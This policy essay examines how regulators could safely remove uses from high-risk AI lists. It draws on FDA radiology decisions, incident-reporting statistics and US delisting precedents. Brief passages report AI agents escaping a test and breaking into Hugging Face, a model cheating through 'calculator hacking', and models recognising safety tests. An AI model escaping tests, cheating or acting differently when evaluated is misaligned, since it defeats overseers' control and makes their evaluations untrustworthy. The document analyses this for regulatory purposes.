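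Harrison.ai's proposed monitoring could have closed some of this gap, but the petition let each maker judge its own product's risk and design a monitoring plan to match. According to Carey, the FDA objected that the petition gave it no way to evaluate those plans. Makers would have decided what was necessary for safety, which the FDA decides in a 510(k) review. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the devices' variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's main concerns.

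The FDA also argued that it had no legal power to grant the request (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The statute allows an exemption only if premarket review is unnecessary, so the agency presumably had no discretion once it had found the review necessary.

Party politics is unlikely to explain the refusal. A new administration withdrew its predecessor's exemption plan in 2021, and that decision could have been partisan. But in 2026 the FDA refused the exemption under the president whose first administration had proposed it, even though the petition appealed to his policy of encouraging industry to try AI first.

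### After the refusal

The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans as another way to reduce repeated submissions. In such a plan, a maker describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new 510(k). This addresses Lunit's complaint about minor updates while keeping an independent check, but it does much less for a company that wants to launch a new product covering dozens of findings.

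In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai used the FDA's best evidence against the agency, arguing that if every submission goes on hold, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The company wants the FDA to rely more on tests of the software alone and less on expensive studies in which many radiologists read the same scans with and without it. It also wants the FDA to give more weight to data from other countries.

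The hold figure doesn't show whether reviewers caught real faults or demanded more testing of software that was already good enough. To find out, we would need to know how often a hold led the maker to improve its software, withdraw a claim or drop a finding that the software could not detect reliably. Harrison.ai says that the FDA does not systematically track products whose scope shrinks during review, and has asked the agency to start. Those records could show that review protects patients, or that it strips useful functions from sound products.

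Later events suggest that the ordinary route is open to broader software. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* reported in September 2026 that the agency had given 510(k) clearance to software that detects several kinds of chest abnormality, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. The developers adapted it from a foundation model, a large model trained for general use. This clearance weakens the claim that the process cannot handle such products, though it doesn't show how long review took or what the maker left out. In November, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the agency gave Harrison.ai's report-drafting software breakthrough status, which brings closer contact with reviewers and faster review. The company still needs the FDA's authorisation to sell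 it.

The FDA had to respond to a specific proposal by a fixed date, and when it refused the exemption, it explained which of the supporters' claims it rejected and why. Future petitioners know that a clean adverse-event record and a clearance for a different product will not suffice, so they can design a narrower request or collect better data. The White House left no comparable record when it cut its own AI list in 2025, and neither did the European Commission in its first review of Annex III.

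## What evidence should be enough to remove an entry?

A regulator that wants to remove an entry because the use has become safe will usually point out that few harms have been recorded. There may be few because the systems are safe, because the high-risk duties are preventing harm that would return once the duties ended, or because people are suffering harm that nobody reports. The record can look the same in all three cases, but removal makes sense only in the first.

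An entry that only duplicates another law is easier to judge if authorities enforce that law. For other entries, the regulator has to interpret the record.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate an incident count into three factors:

recorded harms = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the record

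A falling rate of harm should not be enough to remove an entry if use is growing faster than the rate is falling. By one rough estimate, which extends OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots, Americans had about 4 million chatbot conversations seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share in which the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them fell from 60% to 33%, but the number of these responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

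### Telling the explanations apart

Five kinds of evidence could help a regulator tell whether a use is safe in itself, is safe only because of the duties imposed on it, or causes harm that goes undetected.

| Evidence | If the use is safe | If the duties prevent harm | If harms go unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where the use is not listed | Little harm | More harm than under the duties | Little recorded harm until somebody investigates |
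| Data from before listing | Little harm | More harm than afterwards | Little recorded harm in either period |
| Near misses | Few | Many, which staff or checks catch in time | Few on record |
| Audits of randomly chosen decisions | Few errors | Few errors | Many errors |
| Trial exemptions for some providers | No increase in harm | An increase | No recorded increase without audits |

Comparisons with other countries take little work but are easy to misread. Many firms sell one product worldwide, so software sold in a country without EU-style rules may be just as well tested because it was built to meet the EU's. A clean record there would not show that the duties are unnecessary.

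Europe still has time to collect baseline data before the duties begin in December 2027. After that date, it can compare exempt older systems with regulated newer ones, because both will be in use for some years. These groups will differ in technology as well as regulation, so any comparison would need to match similar products.

A near miss in hiring might be a recruiter noticing that the software has rejected everyone with a career break and reinstating them before any letters go out. Many near misses and few harms would suggest that human oversight, one of the duties, is preventing harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already happened.

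Audits are the best way to find unreported harm, but the best test of whether the duties prevent harm is a trial exemption. A regulator could suspend most duties for randomly chosen providers, keep incident reporting, and audit both the exempt providers and the rest. This would expose some people to more risk and would probably need new legislation. The European Commission expects regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop AI under an authority's supervision, to supply evidence for later reviews. But close supervision is a safeguard, so a good result in a sandbox is weak evidence about what would happen without that supervision.

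A trial would also have to last long enough for problems to emerge. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them. Half of those recalls came more than 458 days after authorisation, so a one-year trial would have missed most of them. A quarter came after about three years or more.

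### How much goes unreported

Most drug side effects still go unreported, even though reports have been collected for decades. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of earlier studies found that voluntary reporting missed as many as 94% of the reactions that active monitoring detected. Even for toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4% of 674 Canadian cases were reported to the national monitoring programme. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that doctors and patients report 5 to 10% of reactions, but says the true extent is unknown.

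AI reporting is much newer, and most public data come from the news. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps that a harm must pass before it appears in a database. Somebody has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of harms passed each step, only 12% would pass all six.

The main databases also give different totals. In spring 2026 the volunteer-supported AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. The OECD's software groups articles published within four days of each other, so a story that returns to the news months later can be counted twice. For the chatbot question, Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's data and were left with one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. Most of the millions of bad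 responses presumably injured nobody, but even if they had caused injuries, few could have reached the news.

News coverage also captures some kinds of harm better than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a reportable event. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so a small firm's exam-monitoring software in Slovenia could fail for years without appearing in them.

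Changes in news coverage over time are the most troublesome bias for a removal decision. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention to AI inflates incident counts, while individual failures may attract less coverage as the systems become routine. A hiring tool that made headlines in 2026 might make the same mistakes in 2030 without a single article, so its record would improve with no improvement in the software.

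Official records have gaps too. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's adverse-event database and safety notices from 18 European countries and found no earlier report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched records by product name, so they may have missed some, and not every recall involves an injury. Still, a regulator that relied on those sources would have found no recorded problems with about half of the devices that later needed correcting.

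Mandatory reporting should provide better evidence than news coverage. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if somebody has died. National authorities must pass every report to the Commission. But a provider can report only incidents it hears about and can plausibly link to its system, and the maker of a hiring tool seldom learns what happened to the people the tool rejected. The duty also applies only to high-risk systems, so if the Commission deletes an entry, the reports stop, and their absence is not evidence that the deletion was safe.

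Even firms that watch their systems closely can miss serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The research organisation GovAI reports in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that, according to California officials, the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI recommends extending such rules to near misses and protecting firms that report early.

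Aviation has long protected people who report safety problems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes EU rules that require people in aviation to report these problems and limit punishment for those who do. Fear still discourages some reports. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites interviews in which pilots said they worried about blame and their careers, as well as a finding that voluntary reports tend to increase after accidents. An AI entry may therefore have more reports than another because people in that industry are more candid, and a regulator that removed entries only because they had the fewest reports would reward industries for not reporting problems.

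A regulator can estimate how many harms go unreported by comparing an audit with the reports it has on file. If auditors find 40 harms and providers had reported four of them, the reporting share is about 10%. With numbers this small, the true share could be between 3% and 24%, so a cautious regulator would assume 3%. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which would also give auditors a second source to check.

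### What a clean record can prove

A clean record sets an upper limit on the rate of harm, and the limit depends on how many uses the record covers. Suppose each use has a probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

With no harm in 30,000 uses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no harm in that many uses would have been below 5%.

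The formula assumes that the record includes every harm. If it includes only a share *r* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*rn*). For example, if only one-tenth of harms are recorded, the bound for 30,000 uses rises to 1 in 1,000.

| Uses with no recorded harm | Every harm reported | A tenth reported | 4% reported, as in the Canadian study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40 |
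| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 4,000 |

Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance warns against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. The warning applies equally to counts of AI incidents based on news reports. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who sees a count of zero to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

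Whether a bound is good enough depends on how many people use the system. If software assesses a million benefit claims a year, a bound of 1 in 1,000 still allows 1,000 harmed claimants a year.

The uses must also be independent, and with AI they often are not. Suppose 60 schools each use the same admissions software on 500 applicants. That makes 30,000 uses, but if a faulty setting would affect every applicant at a school, the regulator has observed only 60 independent cases. The bound is then 3/60, so up to one school in twenty could have the fault.

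Some harm would occur even without AI, because human examiners and recruiters make mistakes too. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, shows how researchers handle this. If none of the 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to develop them even without the drug, so they planned a comparison group of similar size. For an AI entry, the natural comparison is with people who make the same decisions without AI.

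### Why discrimination does not fit the test

The rule of three works only if somebody can recognise each harm individually, and discrimination usually appears only when one compares groups. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs through the same tool, which shortlists 20% of the men and 18% of the women. About 200 women lose a place they would have had under equal treatment. None of them can tell that she is one of the 200, so there may be no complaint or recorded incident. Anyone applying the rule of three would then count all 20,000 applications as harmless uses.

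Comparing the two rates would reveal the problem. With groups of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 1.1 percentage points, so a gap of two points is good evidence of unequal treatment. At one employer with 500 applicants of each sex, chance could easily produce a gap of four points, so somebody has to combine data from many employers to detect a two-point gap.

To remove a hiring entry, a regulator could set the largest acceptable gap in advance, say one percentage point, and require data precise enough to rule out anything larger. Even if the tool treated both groups identically, this would take about 12,300 applicants from each. For smaller groups, such as people with a particular disability, there may never be enough data. Many employers also don't record ethnicity or disability.

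Sidhu and colleagues also note that nobody has settled how to count harm that one model spreads across many people, so the biased tool could count as one incident or as 200. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that incident reports cannot measure harms that are too diffuse or private, and recommend surveys and data from providers instead.

Some rights objections apply even when a system is accurate. For example, a person may object to software that correctly reads emotions at a border crossing. Better accuracy is not a sufficient reason to remove an entry like that, and could make the intrusion worse. Error rates cannot determine whether such a use is acceptable, because that is a political and legal judgement.

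### When removal is worth the risk

No evidence will ever show that an entry is certainly safe, so a regulator needs to know how much doubt it can accept. The following illustration uses invented figures. Removing an entry saves firms €10 million a year for five years if the use is safe, or €50 million in total. If the use is still risky, removal causes a net loss of €100 million a year until the regulator puts the entry back. Let *q* be the chance that the use is still risky and *T* the number of years that relisting takes. The expected gain from removal, in millions of euros, is

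50(1 − *q*) − 100*Tq*

Removal pays when this is positive, which means when *q* is below 50/(50 + 100*T*).

| Time until relisting | Removal pays if the chance of remaining risk is below |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 in 2 |
| 1 year | 1 in 3 |
| 3 years | 1 in 7 |
| 5 years | 1 in 11 |

A regulator that can put an entry back on the list in one year can accept more than twice as much doubt about removing it as a regulator that needs three years. Faster relisting can therefore make up for some weakness in the evidence, but only if somebody notices the harm.

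The 95% bound is not the same thing as *q*, and it does not mean that the use has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That chance also depends on how dangerous the use seemed beforehand. Suppose reviewers initially think it equally likely that a use is safe or that it causes harm once in every 1,000 uses, and then see 3,000 uses with no recorded harm. If every harm would have been recorded, the chance that the use is risky falls from 50% to about 5%, well below 1 in 7. If only a tenth of harms would have been recorded, it falls to just 43%, and reviewers would need a clean record of about 18,000 uses to get it down to 1 in 7.

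Collecting more evidence is often better than deciding at once. Suppose the chance of remaining risk is 1 in 10 and relisting takes three years. Immediate removal has an expected gain of €15 million, so it is justified under the simple rule. But if a €1 million audit could establish within a year whether the risk remains, waiting for it would be worth €35 million, because the regulator would lose one year of savings but avoid any risk of a three-year mistake. Immediate removal would be better only if the chance of risk were below about 1 in 28. Real audits are less conclusive than this, but waiting for one can still be worthwhile when a mistake costs far more than a delay.

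### Should removal need stronger proof than addition?

One argument for requiring stronger proof before removing an entry is that some harms are irreversible. A firm can stop paying for unnecessary documentation the day the entry is removed, but a family that lost its home because a benefits system wrongly cut off its income may never get the home back. Under the precautionary principle, regulators should protect people from a serious danger without waiting for full proof of it. By the same principle, doubt about whether an entry can safely be removed is a reason to keep it.

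Providers and deployers have the logs and test results, so they would have a reason to collect as little data as possible if regulators had to prove that a listed use was still dangerous. Requiring those who want a removal to prove that the use is safe gives these firms a reason to measure harm carefully.

A mistaken removal is also harder to discover than an unnecessary entry. Keeping an entry generates logs, incident reports and inspection results, which can eventually show that it is unnecessary. Removing an entry ends most of that reporting, so if the removal was a mistake, the harm it causes is harder to detect.

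Keeping an unnecessary entry can also harm people. Suppose a town could use software to find families who qualify for support but have never claimed it, but decides not to because the high-risk duties would cost too much. Those families go without money they need, and a winter without heating is as irreversible as many of the harms that the duties prevent. They will probably never learn about the software, so no database will record their loss. Precaution therefore does not automatically favour keeping the entry. The criteria in Article 7, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include such benefits, but someone still has to estimate them.

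Requiring strong evidence to remove an entry is harder to defend if legislators added it without similarly strong evidence. If they added it as a forecast, their early guess may stay on the list for decades.

Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates the threshold for listing a use from the amount of proof needed to add or remove it. With the invented figures above and a three-year delay in correcting mistakes, it is worth listing a new use whenever the chance that it is risky exceeds 1 in 7. The same threshold applies to removal, so a regulator should add a use on fairly modest suspicion and remove one only when it is at least 86% confident that the use is safe. Removal needs stronger proof only because mistaken removals do more harm than mistaken additions.

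Any further margin in favour of existing entries needs its own justification. Some margin is reasonable because firms lose money if an entry keeps moving on and off the list, and because removal cuts off information. Neither reason justifies Article 7's rule that an entry must stay until no significant risk remains, whatever the duties cost.

The evidence required should also depend on how severe the harm is. A student wrongly accused of cheating by software can often appeal or resit the exam, but a patient may die if software ranks their emergency call too low. Although neither harm counts as easily reversible under Article 7, the Commission could still consider severity and demand much more evidence before removing the entry on emergency calls.

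### Evidence that goes out of date

Evidence about one generation of AI may not hold for the next. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that until July 2025, ChatGPT's default model responded badly in about 60% of difficult conversations about self-harm. The share fell to about 20% after OpenAI introduced a new model in August, and to 8% after an update in October. A rate measured in June would therefore have been far too high by December. Later versions could also be worse, in which case the old rate would be too low.

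Until recently, there was little evidence on how well developers' pre-release tests predict a new model's behaviour in use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried a new method at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about what the model had done. After release, they measured how often the model misbehaved in real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

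The method usually predicted correctly whether the rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall between models when the rate changed by at least half. On the kinds of misbehaviour where the two approaches could be compared, it was right 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's standard tests with difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within two to five times the real one.

Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for the newest model was 21 times too low. They expected a form of cheating called calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but found it in 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not fully reproduce the tools and settings the model had in real use. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. That assumption works well when little changes, but a regulator deciding whether to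 remove an entry needs to know about the cases where something does change.

These results come from one company's chatbot, so they are only a rough guide to other uses. They suggest that a regulator should leave a wide margin around any forecast. If tests predict one harm in 10,000 uses, the regulator should check that removal would still be justified at one in 2,000. A hiring firm could do something similar by running last year's applications through the new version of its screening tool and comparing the shortlists.

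A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers compare how often it mentions being tested during safety tests and in real use. Frequent mentions during tests suggest that the tests are unrealistic. But the developers acknowledge that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lack of mentions does not show that the results are reliable. This matters mainly for listed systems built on general-purpose models, and much less for a simple credit-scoring formula.

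The FDA would not accept clearance of one radiology product as proof that its maker's next product was safe, and a new version of the same product can raise a similar doubt. A decision to remove an entry should therefore state which properties of the systems it relied on. For exam monitoring, they might be these:

- The software detects only a second face or a second voice, and does not infer emotions or intentions.
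- A teacher reviews every recording before the school accuses anyone.
- The model does not change between tested releases.
- False alarms are about equally common for students of different skin colours and for students with and without disabilities.

Such a statement would show when the evidence had stopped applying. If most schools switched to AI agents that judged students' honesty, the first property would no longer hold, and it would be clear before any harm was recorded that the case for removal needed fresh evidence.

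## What would a removal procedure with safeguards look like?

A removal procedure with safeguards would require the regulator to look for entries that no longer belong on the list, publicly test the case for removing each one, and continue to monitor a use after the legal duties attached to it end. No AI law has such a procedure yet. American regulators have tried most of these steps on two other lists, one of hazardous wastes and one of financial firms whose collapse could damage the economy.

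### Petitions to delist a hazardous waste

American law treats many industrial wastes as hazardous because of the process that produced them. Sludge from electroplating, for example, is listed as hazardous whatever it contains. Congress and the EPA knew that such broad categories would include some harmless waste, so a factory can petition the agency to exclude its own waste.

eCFR's *Petitions to amend part 261 to exclude a waste*, the current regulation, requires the factory to supply evidence that its waste meets none of the criteria for which the EPA listed that kind of waste and passes the general tests for flammable, corrosive, reactive and toxic materials. The factory must test at least four samples, taken over a long enough period to show how much the waste varies. It must also assess whether its manufacturing process could produce waste unlike the samples, and certify everything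 under penalty of law. If the EPA has reason to suspect a hazard that played no part in the original listing, it must consider that too.

Approval usually comes with conditions. In May 2020 the oil company WRB Refining asked the agency to exclude 7,000 cubic yards of sludge from stormwater tanks in Borger, Texas. According to EPA's *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste; Final Rule* (2025), the agency modelled how chemicals in the sludge might reach people through water and air if it went to an ordinary landfill. It granted the request in June 2025 on these terms:

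- WRB must test the sludge, and must still treat any that exceeds set limits as hazardous.
- If it changes its process in a way that could affect the waste, it must tell the EPA and get written approval before it treats the new waste as harmless.
- It must keep its records for at least five years.
- It must report any later data that show a chemical above its limit within ten days, and the EPA can then suspend or revoke the exclusion.
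- If it supplied false information, the EPA can treat the exclusion as void from the start.

The agency's own evaluation, EPA's *RCRA Hazardous Waste Delisting* (2002), covers the first 20 years of the programme:

| Outcome of petitions, 1980–1999 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant withdrew | 503 | 56% |
| Incomplete or still under review | 122 | 13% |
| Granted | 115 | 13% |
| Denied | 108 | 12% |
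| Referred to a state | 32 | 4% |
| Dismissed without further review | 26 | 3% |

A petition cost the applicant about $82,000 and the agency about $28,000. The EPA estimated that, after these costs, the programme had saved between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion by 2000. The yearly savings add up to about $1.1 billion, and the agency compounded them at 2% or 7% interest, which accounts for most of the range. The agency also assumed that factories would have kept producing the same waste indefinitely. Even so, the savings were several times the cost of the petitions.

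The EPA knew much less about safety. It acknowledged that it had no evidence "of releases or lack of releases" from delisted waste, and that it had made minimal efforts to check on past decisions. It had revoked one exclusion, in 1997, after learning that the waste sat in more alkaline conditions than the agency had assumed in its landfill models, so the waste could leak more of its contents. In 1998 the agency adopted a policy of conditional delisting and a way to reopen decisions quickly, and WRB's approval includes both.

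The programme's early years went badly. Compton and Patterson (1984), in *Delisting Hazardous Wastes*, report that the EPA had received more than 700 petitions by 1984 and made a final decision on about ten. The two lawyers had represented the steel industry, which waited more than three years for a decision on one of its sludges. The EPA had proposed to list that sludge for its lead and chromium, based on a single sample. By October 1981 the agency accepted that neither metal was a problem, but it spent over two more years considering nickel and decided only after the industry sued. In 1984 Congress gave the agency a 24-month deadline for decisions. WRB's petition still took five years, although the 24 months may have started only when the agency considered the application complete.

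Each of these exclusions applies to one facility and leaves the waste listed for all others, so it resembles the AI Act's exemption for a single system more than the removal of an entry. The steel petition is a closer precedent for removing or narrowing an entry because it covered a whole industry. Individual petitions can also improve a list, since the EPA used what it learned from them to refine its descriptions of hazardous wastes.

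### Four financial firms

After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American regulators. If a non-bank financial firm's distress could threaten the financial system, the council can designate it a systemically important financial institution (SIFI), which places it under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. The council must re-evaluate each designation at least once a year (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016). It must end the designation if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, find that the firm no longer meets the standard for designation. Unlike Article 7 of the AI Act, the law governing these designations sets the same standard for adding and removing firms.

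The council designated four firms, and all had left by October 2018, as American Banker's *Prudential, the last nonbank SIFI, sheds the label* recounts:

| Firm | Designated | Left | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It had sold more than half its assets and relied less on short-term funding |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council released it after it restructured |
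| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A judge ruled that the council had not established its real potential for insolvency |
| Prudential | 2013 | October 2018 | The council found no significant risk that it could threaten financial stability |

GE Capital's exit is the clearest success. In 2013 it was the largest issuer of commercial paper, a form of short-term corporate debt, with $43 billion outstanding. In early 2015 it began meeting officials about how its planned changes might reduce the risk it posed to the financial system. It asked for release on 31 March 2016 and got it on 28 June. The council published its reasons but left out confidential data.

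Prudential's release is more controversial. The company said it had never met the standard for designation, according to ThinkAdvisor (2018). Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases ‘Too-Big-to-Fail’ Label on Prudential* (2018) reports that the Trump administration was moving away from naming individual firms and towards monitoring broader risks, and Braun (2021) links the release to this change of approach. *The Last SIFI*, a Stanford Law Review article, calls the release unwise and illegal. An annual review can therefore release a firm because either its business or the government's approach has changed, and the official procedure is the same in both cases.

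GE Capital could get its designation removed by changing its own business, which gave it a reason to do so. A company that makes exam-monitoring software has no such incentive under Annex III, because the entry also covers its competitors' products and would remain however safe its own became.

### Eight steps and what they cost

A removal procedure for an AI list could combine parts of both models in eight steps:

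| Step | Main choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exit condition, written when lawmakers add the entry | Precise or general | A precise condition can miss unforeseen harms, and a general one is hard to test |
| Scheduled review of every entry | All entries each year, or a few at a time | Yearly reviews may be shallow, and a slow rotation leaves bad entries in place |
| Petitions from firms and affected people | How much evidence to demand | High demands exclude people without data, and low ones attract weak petitions |
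| Independent assessment, which the regulator publishes | How much data to reveal | Publication can expose trade secrets, and secrecy stops outsiders checking the work |
| Graded outcomes | How many options short of removal | More options mean more disputes over boundaries |
| Reasoned decision, open to court review | Who can sue | Wide access brings delay, and narrow access lets mistakes stand |
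| Monitoring | How long to continue | Firms keep paying for some reports |
| Fast relisting | Automatic, or by a new decision | Automatic relisting can follow a false alarm, and a new decision takes time |

An exit condition states what must become true before an entry can be removed from the list. For exam monitoring, the condition might be that false accusations are no more common than with human invigilators. The steel industry knew what it had to address because the EPA had named lead and chromium as its concerns. The dispute over nickel shows why a regulator must also be able to consider new hazards, since nickel might have been dangerous. A fair compromise would let the regulator raise a new hazard only if it has some evidence and does so within a set period after a petition, such as six months.

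At each scheduled review, reviewers should consider whether to widen, keep, narrow or remove each entry. American device law goes further by requiring the FDA to look for rules to relax. At least every five years, the agency must publish a list of the class II device types that it thinks no longer need premarket review. Article 112 gives the European Commission no equivalent task, and the Commission's duty to review Annex III each year lasts only as long as its power to amend the list.

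Petitions would let outsiders start a review between scheduled ones. The Endangered Species Act uses the same petition process to add and remove species. Officials first decide whether a petition contains substantial information. If it does, they start a full review and must reach a decision within 12 months of receiving the petition. This screening limits the time they spend on weak requests.

Firms may hesitate to petition because their competitors would share the benefit. If removal saved a provider €20,000 a year, a €100,000 petition would take five years to pay for itself, while rivals who paid nothing would save the same amount. Most petitions would therefore come from trade associations or very large companies. People harmed by a system don't have the provider's data, so they should need only a plausible, documented complaint, after which the authority could demand the provider's test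 results.

The regulator, not the petitioner, should choose the independent assessor. WRB's case suggests why someone outside the agency should check the figures. One table in the EPA's notice lists lead leaching from the sludge at up to 1.42 milligrams per litre, against a maximum of 0.702. The final conditions allow 14.7. The agency did not explain the difference in the notice, though there may be a good reason for it, such as a revised model.

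After the assessment, the regulator could narrow the entry, suspend some duties, move the use to a lighter tier or remove the entry. It should publish its reasons, including why it accepted or rejected the assessor's advice. EU treaties already require the Commission to give reasons. National governments can challenge its decisions in court, but consumer groups usually can't. EU environmental law partly addresses this by letting campaign groups ask the Commission to review its own non-legislative acts and go to court over the reply.

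The Commission could already publish exit conditions, ask all four questions in its reviews, invite petitions and pay for independent assessments. It would need new legislation to create a lighter tier, give petitioners a right to an answer, or keep any duties in force after it deleted an entry.

### If nobody decides in time

Any procedure with deadlines needs a rule for what happens when the regulator misses one:

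| Default | Effect of doing nothing | Who gains from delay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent listing | The entry stays | People who want the duties to continue | Annex III |
| Expiry unless renewed | The entry ends on a fixed date | People who want the duties to end | Australian federal regulations |
| Removal after a missed deadline | The entry ends if the regulator doesn't answer a petition in time | The petitioner | The FDA's 180-day rule for class II exemptions |

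The right default depends on which mistake would cost more. In the previous section's invented figures, an unnecessary entry wastes €10 million a year and a mistaken removal causes a net loss of €100 million a year. If *q* is the chance that the use is still risky and the regulator does nothing, the expected cost is €10(1 − *q*) million a year if the entry stays and €100*q* million if it is removed. Automatic removal is therefore the better default only when *q* is below 1 in 11, and a regulator that has missed its deadline may not know whether it is.

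Removing an entry when officials miss a deadline has another weakness, because the petitioner chooses when the deadline period begins. A trade association could file petitions against several entries at once when it knew the responsible office was short of staff. Expiry dates at least let officials plan years ahead. They might suit an entry that lawmakers added on thin evidence because they predicted a harm, if that harm is mild.

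For most of Annex III, the safest default is probably permanent listing with a court-enforceable duty to answer petitions. Alternatively, removals could expire instead of entries. The EPA once granted more than 150 temporary exclusions before it had fully reviewed the wastes, and in 1984 Congress decided that these would lapse unless they received final approval within two years. Under such a rule, firms would get early relief but lose it unless they produced the evidence for a permanent decision.

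### Safeguards against removing an entry too soon

A regulator that removes an entry should keep registration and incident reporting in force for some years, so it can still find out if the removal was a mistake. Providers should also keep their technical documentation, so they can comply again quickly if the entry is restored. Both requirements cost much less than the full set of duties.

Removing a use in stages limits the damage from a mistake. The first stage might cover a tenth of all decisions, chosen by type of use or size of provider. With the same invented figures, a mistake that the regulator discovers after a year would cost €10 million instead of €100 million. If the use turned out to be safe, firms would lose €9 million in savings by waiting a year for the rest of the removal.

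The regulator should also decide in advance what would trigger relisting. Some triggers should concern harm, such as an audit that finds errors above a set rate, and others the assumptions behind the removal, such as a shift to a new technique. WRB's conditions include both kinds, since the company must report excessive chemical levels and changes in its process. The exclusion that the EPA revoked in 1997 failed because of a wrong assumption about the landfill, the kind of error that a regulator counting recorded harms would discover late, if at all.

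Triggers can also produce false alarms. If a yearly audit has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five years is 23%. If a second, independent audit must confirm the first, that chance falls to about 1%. For severe harms, such as a misranked emergency call, the regulator could restore the duties at once and run the second audit afterwards.

Relisting a use under the current AI Act could be difficult. Under Article 7, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a use that the Commission had removed as safe would have to pass the ordinary test for additions. If its risk turned out to be significant but lower than that of the remaining entries, the Commission might be unable to put it back. A removal procedure would therefore need a separate test for relisting, for example that the use no longer meets the conditions for its removal. The Act also has no urgent procedure,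 so relisting could take effect only after the usual objection period. Some other EU laws let an urgent delegated act take effect immediately, subject to later objection.

Petitioners should disclose who paid for their evidence, how much they expect to save, and whether they already meet any conditions they propose. Such conditions can favour established companies, as in Harrison.ai's petition to the FDA. The assessor could use these disclosures to decide what to check most closely, though they wouldn't show that a petitioner was wrong.

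Article 7 already forbids removals that reduce the overall level of protection. To make this rule workable, the Commission could borrow the non-inferiority margin from drug trials, in which researchers decide beforehand how much worse a new treatment may be and still count as equivalent. For exam monitoring, the margin might be one extra false accusation per 10,000 exams. Evidence that ruled out a larger increase would satisfy the rule. A margin of zero could never be met, since no study can exclude a tiny increase.

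### Would anything ever leave?

One objection is that this procedure has so many safeguards that no entry would ever be removed. A removal could be stopped at the exit condition, the screening of petitions, the assessment, the Commission's decision, the objection period or a court challenge. If an unnecessary entry had an independent 80% chance of passing each of these six steps, it would have a 26% chance of being removed. Even at 95% for each step, about a quarter of unnecessary entries would stay on the list.

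This is a good reason not to add more hurdles before the decision. Monitoring and relisting don't lower those odds, because they come afterwards. Faster relisting also lets a regulator accept more doubt when deciding on a removal. Legislators who want a safe and usable procedure should put most of the safeguards after removal.

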